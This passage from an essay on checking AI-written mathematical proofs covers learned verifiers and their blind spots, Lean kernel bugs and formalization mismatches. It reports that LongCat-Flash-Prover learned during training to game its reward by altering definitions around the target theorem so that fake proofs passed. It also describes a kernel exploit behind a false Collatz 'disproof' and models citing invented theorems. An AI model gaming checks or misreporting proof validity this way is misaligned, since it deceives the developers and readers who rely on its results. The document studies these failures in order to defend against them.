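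QED's verifier compares the original statement word by word with what the proof establishes, and automatically fails the proof if they differ. This check would catch most of the examples above, but a proof can keep the same words and change their meaning. On Problem 10 of the second batch, Momus kept the term "proper proximality" but defined it incorrectly.

Reading a statement too literally causes a different problem. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave GPT models 200 conjectures from recent papers, and the models proposed counterexamples to 70. Some of these relied on objects that the conjectures' authors had probably meant to exclude, such as a group with one element or a graph with one vertex. The models sometimes noted that they had refuted the conjecture only as written. A word-by-word comparison would find nothing wrong with such an answer,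 because the mistake is in the original conjecture.

AI-written papers also contain wrong or missing conditions. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* quotes OpenAI's announcement that its repairs to 14 of the October manuscripts included "corrected statements" and "clearer hypotheses".

### A reversed condition

An August 2026 note reported a reversed condition in a lemma from "Ten Advances", a collection of results OpenAI released that month. The lemma is in the chapter on quantum parallel repetition, which studies games that two cooperating players play many times at once. Proofs in this area often select a few rounds such that players who win those will probably win any other given round. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) states a lemma of this kind with the condition in the correct direction.

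Let p be the probability that the players win every round, and choose a small number ε. Start with no rounds selected, then repeat this step:

- Suppose the players have won all the selected rounds. If some other round then has a probability of less than 1 − ε of being won, select it too.

Each new selection multiplies the probability of winning all the selected rounds by less than 1 − ε. That probability can never fall below p, so the process stops after at most

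log(1/p) / (−log(1 − ε))

selections. For p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 65, however many rounds the game has. When the process stops, every remaining round has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being won, which is what the proof needs.

If we reverse the condition and select rounds that the players will probably win, both conclusions fail. Selecting a round that they are certain to win doesn't reduce the probability, so nothing limits the number of selections. The process stops when the players' probability of winning each remaining round is below 1 − ε, which is the opposite of what the proof needs.

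A specialist knows which way the condition should go and may correct it without noticing, as readers do with missing hypotheses, but a verifier has to run the procedure as written. The slip gives little reason to doubt the theorem, since Liu records that OpenAI released Lean certificates for all ten results. But anyone who copies the lemma from the text will copy the error, and later work, such as *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026), cites the chapter.

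### Length and fluency in place of a reason

To avoid being misled by fluent writing, a verifier has to find the step the theorem depends on and judge whether the proof justifies it. First Proof's referees repeatedly found that AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. One solution to Problem 8 was clearly written, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that cited irrelevant works.

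An and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments. QED's prover must therefore mark each difficult original step and explain it in full, without words such as "clearly". The verifier checks that the prover has marked the right steps. Without this rule, the prover worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper bound on two probability problems that needed both.

Referees already look for a sudden loss of detail like this as a warning sign, and a verifier could too. But a prover trained against such a verifier might learn to fill the difficult step with more text, which would remove the warning sign and leave the gap.

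Fluent AI writing can also mislead experts. In a passage skybrian quotes, Kevin Buzzard says he asked two AI models to write an account of some standard algebra. He read it and missed a false claim, which another company's AI tool then refuted with an explicit counterexample.

Learned verifiers differ in how they respond to length. Long wrong proofs fooled two small judges in FormalRewardBench far more often than they fooled Claude Opus 4.5. When Yue and Vance rewarded length directly, training made answers longer, but the wrong solutions that spread in Wang's experiments were not unusually long.

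The scoring rule can also encourage wrong proofs. If a wrong proof and an admission of failure both receive 0, a prover loses no points by submitting a proof that is probably wrong. First Proof's third batch gave negative scores for wrong solutions and zero for blank ones. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), one system, Siege, declined to submit five of the ten solutions.

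### What AI reviewers missed

Some wrong proofs have already passed AI review. Liu describes OSVerify, a checker in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real and serious. It found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. In many historical cases, too, the theorem was true but the proof was faulty.

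Liu and two colleagues also used AI to write a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Three AI systems found no error in an early draft over twelve rounds of checks, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places. In another project, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof that had passed a review by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. Liu chose the examples and helped to develop some of the systems in these notes, so the examples show that AI reviewers can miss serious errors but not how often they do.

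*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested this kind of checker on 59 invalid and 35 valid First Proof solutions. Liu reports the share of invalid solutions each method could reject while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones, which here means at most one. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, a single judgement of the whole solution rejected none. A vote among 16 judgements rejected 35.9%, OSVerify rejected 58.0%, and a version with extra training rejected 62.3%. The researchers chose a weak model to imitate problems that are too hard for a strong one.

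*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports a test on 24 errors that referees had found in second-batch solutions. Its method, which checks a proof in separate modules, found about two thirds of the errors, while a model reading the original text found a little over half. The method also checked whether the proof had established the right statement.

QED's verifier did better in practice. It accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. This is encouraging because the prover had used the verifier's comments to revise rejected proofs, which gave it repeated chances to get a wrong proof accepted. But even if 10% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, there would be about a 17% chance that all 17 were correct. Revising a proof a few times also puts much less pressure on a verifier than training does.

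### Flaws that history did not predict

Historical authors misquoted theorems, but none of the cases in the record depends on an invented one. On Problem 4 of the second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. Momus supported its wrong definition of proper proximality with a paper that predates the general definition. Invented references are easier to catch than Roby's kind of mistake, since a verifier only has to check whether the cited paper contains the theorem.

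Some solutions had the opposite fault and used a source without naming it. One correct solution to Problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line in places, reusing its terminology and even its letter labels, but never cited it. A tool that checks only the listed references will miss this.

The meaningless strings that some judges accept as correct answers have no historical counterpart either. First Proof's referees also found mathematically meaningless sentences, including one about evaluating a "ring at a vector space". The solution containing that sentence opened with a statement that it was only partial, but then continued largely as if it were complete.

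An AI prover and its verifier can also be more alike than an author and a referee. In early versions of QED, the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own work. Human authors miss flaws in their own work too, which is one reason journals use outside referees. A developer who uses copies of one model for both jobs loses the protection of an outside check.

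### Scorecard

The table covers whether AI provers make each predicted mistake and whether AI checkers miss it. No one has tested the further prediction, for any of the six mistakes, that training against a learned verifier makes the mistake more common in proofs.

| Predicted flaw | AI provers make it | AI checkers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False, misquoted or misapplied citation | Supported: decisive in nine of 22 failed second-batch solutions | Supported: some got past systems that tried to check citations |
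| Extension without an argument | Supported: two clear examples from a weaker model | Weakly supported: a phrase-based check missed both |
| Omitted case | Supported, mostly by crude examples | Untested as a separate kind of error |
| Steps that work only separately | Supported by one clear example | Untested |
| Altered statement or wrong condition | Supported by several studies | Supported by one example: a QEDBench judge gave 0.9 to a proof that lacked a needed condition |
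| Length or fluency in place of a reason | Supported: a recurring complaint from First Proof's referees | Supported for two small judges, contradicted for Claude Opus 4.5 |

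## What changes when a formal proof checker gives the verdict

Replacing the learned verifier with a formal proof checker such as Lean rules out five of the six predicted flaws. A formal proof can't rest on a misquoted theorem, an argument nobody wrote out, an incomplete list of cases, conflicting steps or fluent writing. The sixth flaw, a statement that differs from the intended one, remains possible. Developers also have to trust the checker's kernel and the scripts that run it.

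### How the kernel checks a step

In Lean, a statement is a type, which works like a label, and a proof is an expression with that label. The kernel works out the expression's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. A theorem with a condition behaves like a function. For example, the theorem that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor takes a number k and a proof that k > 1, and returns a proof that k has a prime factor. If an author supplies only a proof that k > 0, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step.

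A citation in Lean links to the theorem itself, so an author who misremembers the theorem, as Roby did, gets an error. In Lean, Kempe would have had to prove that the red–yellow path still existed after the first swap, which is sometimes false.

An author can still leave a gap deliberately, by writing the placeholder "sorry" or declaring a new axiom. Both are easy to find, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Proofs that use Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, normally need only three standard axioms. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is known to be free of contradiction exactly when there is no contradiction in ordinary set theory extended with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets. Few mathematicians would expect a contradiction in that extended theory.

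### A proof of the wrong statement

Problem 480 on the list of questions posed by Paul Erdős concerns an infinite sequence x(1), x(2), x(3), … of numbers between 0 and 1. It asks whether infinitely many pairs m and n satisfy

|x(m + n) − x(m)| ≤ 1/(√5 · n)

An AI found a trivial proof of the Lean version because the formalization contained an error. Questions like this are easy to trivialize by accident. For example, if n is allowed to be 0, the left side is 0 for every m, and so is the right side, because Lean defines division by zero to give 0.

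A correct formal statement can also be weaker than the claim it accompanies. Xena gives an example from OpenAI's October release. One paper there claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the paper's Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a substantial result that is not the conjecture.

In one small audit, mismatches of this kind were much more common than problems with the kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) describes an AI-written website's recheck of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26. But AI agents that compared the files with the site's text found thirteen passages that claimed more than the files prove, and listed twenty further discrepancies to deal with later.

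### A conclusion among the hypotheses

A formal theorem can also assume what it is supposed to prove. In FormaTheoria's Lean version of a result numbered Theorem 12.6, some of the conclusions were mistakenly included as hypotheses. A theorem of the form "if A and B, then B" is valid for any A and B, so the kernel accepts it. Checking the list of axioms doesn't reveal the problem either, because a hypothesis is not an axiom.

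The mistake was found only when a later theorem needed Theorem 12.6. Applying a theorem requires proving its hypotheses, and the hypotheses of Theorem 12.6 now included what it was supposed to provide. If nothing else had depended on Theorem 12.6, the error could have stayed in the library indefinitely. Nie and colleagues use separate reviewers to look for translation errors. A pilot study suggests this review is needed, since only six of ten translations were correct without it.

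A hypothesis that openly states what remains to be proved is useful. Fukui put the missing claim about magic squares into the Lean theorem as a hypothesis, and the kernel confirmed that the rest of the argument follows from it. That theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, so someone who checked only the axioms might think that Fukui had solved the problem.

### The Collatz "disproof"

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written by someone else in another programming language.

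The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check that part, but its older version had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to pass both checkers. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

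Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through, and nanoda had failed here too. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that a security-focused AI from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, although someone who knows the bugs in both checkers can sometimes get a wrong proof past them both.

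Programmers can fix a bug in a proof checker's kernel once and then run the repaired program on every old proof, but when a learned verifier keeps missing a flaw, its developers can't simply correct the line of code responsible. Programmers can also prove properties of the kernel itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

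Con-leche's guarantee depends on the consistency of the underlying set theory and on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

### Loopholes around the kernel

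Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But a model has learned to exploit the scripts around Lean's kernel. The Chinese company Meituan trained LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model with 560 billion parameters, by rewarding it for Lean proofs that passed an automatic check. Around the 80th training step, the share of its proofs that passed surged.

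The developers found that the check, taken from existing open-source tools, tested only whether the file compiled and whether the text of the target theorem was unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file. It needed some of this freedom to write helper lemmas, but a theorem's meaning also depends on the definitions and commands that come before it, and the model learned to use these to make fake proofs pass.

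The developers then wrote a program that breaks each proof into its grammatical parts and looks for forbidden ones. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* compares the two resulting models on 1,024 training problems.

| Cumulative checks | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
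| The new program also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Under the old reward, about 71% of the proofs that passed the first two checks were fakes. The model's apparent success rate was 97.6%, but it solved 286 problems with real proofs, while the model trained with the repaired reward solved 499. About 29% of the second model's proofs that passed the first two checks still failed the third, though they no longer earned a reward. These figures depend on the new program recognizing every trick, since any fake it misses would count as a real proof for either model.

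So a sound kernel doesn't protect a training run if the reward depends on a weaker check. These loopholes spread within about 80 steps, through the same selection that spreads a learned verifier's blind spots. They were much easier to fix, however, because the developers could read the fake proofs, identify the tricks and write exact rules against them, whereas nobody can write an exact rule against overlooking a case in a prose proof.

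### Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 12, 2026, eight days before Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

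Alpöge's release raised these questions in an extreme form. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument, so referees had no prose proof to read.

The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it long before the proof existed. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. In ordinary mathematics the function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Fukui reports that Buzzard and a colleague, Ellenberg, noticed that an early version of the statement depended on the arbitrary value at 1. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false whether or not the original hypothesis is true. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe a formal statement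 of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), showed that the value is about −0.98. The current statement excludes 1 anyway.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, added another safeguard by linking the result to formal proofs that the hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities about whole numbers. One such inequality, due to Guy Robin, is

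σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n) for every n > 5040

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is about 0.577. A reader can understand this without having to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

The other three questions needed computers more than judgement. Sutherland's log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. To answer the third question, the community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and loaded only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Alpöge's files could not have changed the meaning of this reference copy, so the kind of trick LongCat-Flash-Prover learned would not have worked.

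For the fourth question, volunteers exported the proof as plain data, so that malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere, and ran several checkers on it. Nanoda took 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. The versions of con-leche and its Rust counterpart that came with Lean could not process one definition in the proof and gave no verdict, but a newer con-leche accepted the proof. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. An error in the proof would have had to get past the official kernel, several other checkers written in different languages, and two with formal proofs of their own soundness.

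### Where a learned judge comes back

A training run can automate answering the last three of Buzzard's questions, but not the first. Experts spent years getting one famous statement right, and training a prover takes many thousands of statements. Meituan's developers had a model translate problems into Lean and a language model judge whether each translation kept the original meaning. LongCat-Flash-Prover scored 100% on two of seven translation tests, with eight attempts allowed per problem and that kind of judge scoring the results. The judge may have missed errors, since even Browning and colleagues made translation mistakes in statements they wrote by hand.

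The problem is worse if developers decide whether to reward a prose proof by having an AI translate it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a translation Lean accepts does not show that the original argument was right, because the translator may have changed the argument to make it compile. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the formal theorem, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists among the results already formalized. But readers who want to reuse the written argument still have to check it themselves.

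Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but people can still check a particular translation. The practical danger for training is that a translator silently repairs a false step and the prover earns a reward for writing it. For example, Lean can confirm the four colour theorem, but a model that writes Kempe's flawed proof of it should not earn a reward.

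### Missing hypotheses in print and in Lean

The remaining errors in formal statements resemble the missing hypotheses in printed theorems, but the ones that pass Lean's check are different. A printed theorem that lacks a condition is usually too strong, like the false *Annals* theorems that Browning and colleagues found. Lean cannot accept a proof of a false statement unless the software has a bug. For example, the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros can be stated in Lean, but it can't be proved because it is false.

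Lean does accept proofs of statements that claim too little. Theorem 12.6 claimed too little because it had too many hypotheses. A missing condition can also weaken a statement if it would have restricted something the prover gets to choose. For example, Erdős's question is whether certain pairs *exist*, so allowing 0 makes it easy, whereas allowing 0 makes Fermat's Last Theorem false because the theorem is about *all* whole numbers of a certain kind.

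These differences affect what a prover learns. If a formal statement is false, every attempt fails and the prover learns nothing from it. If the statement is accidentally easy, the prover is rewarded for a valid proof that shows less than intended. This does little harm when someone else chose the statement. It is more dangerous when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, because training can favour statements that are easy to prove over faithful ones. Fukui similarly argues that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the person who proved it also chose it.

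Someone still has to read the statement, and people tend to read what they expect to see. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than a full proof, but they can still be long. According to Xena, the definitions behind Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines. In mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it. That is good evidence against some mistakes. If a sporadic group were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if the list contained an extra entry, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and Lean would still accept the proof.
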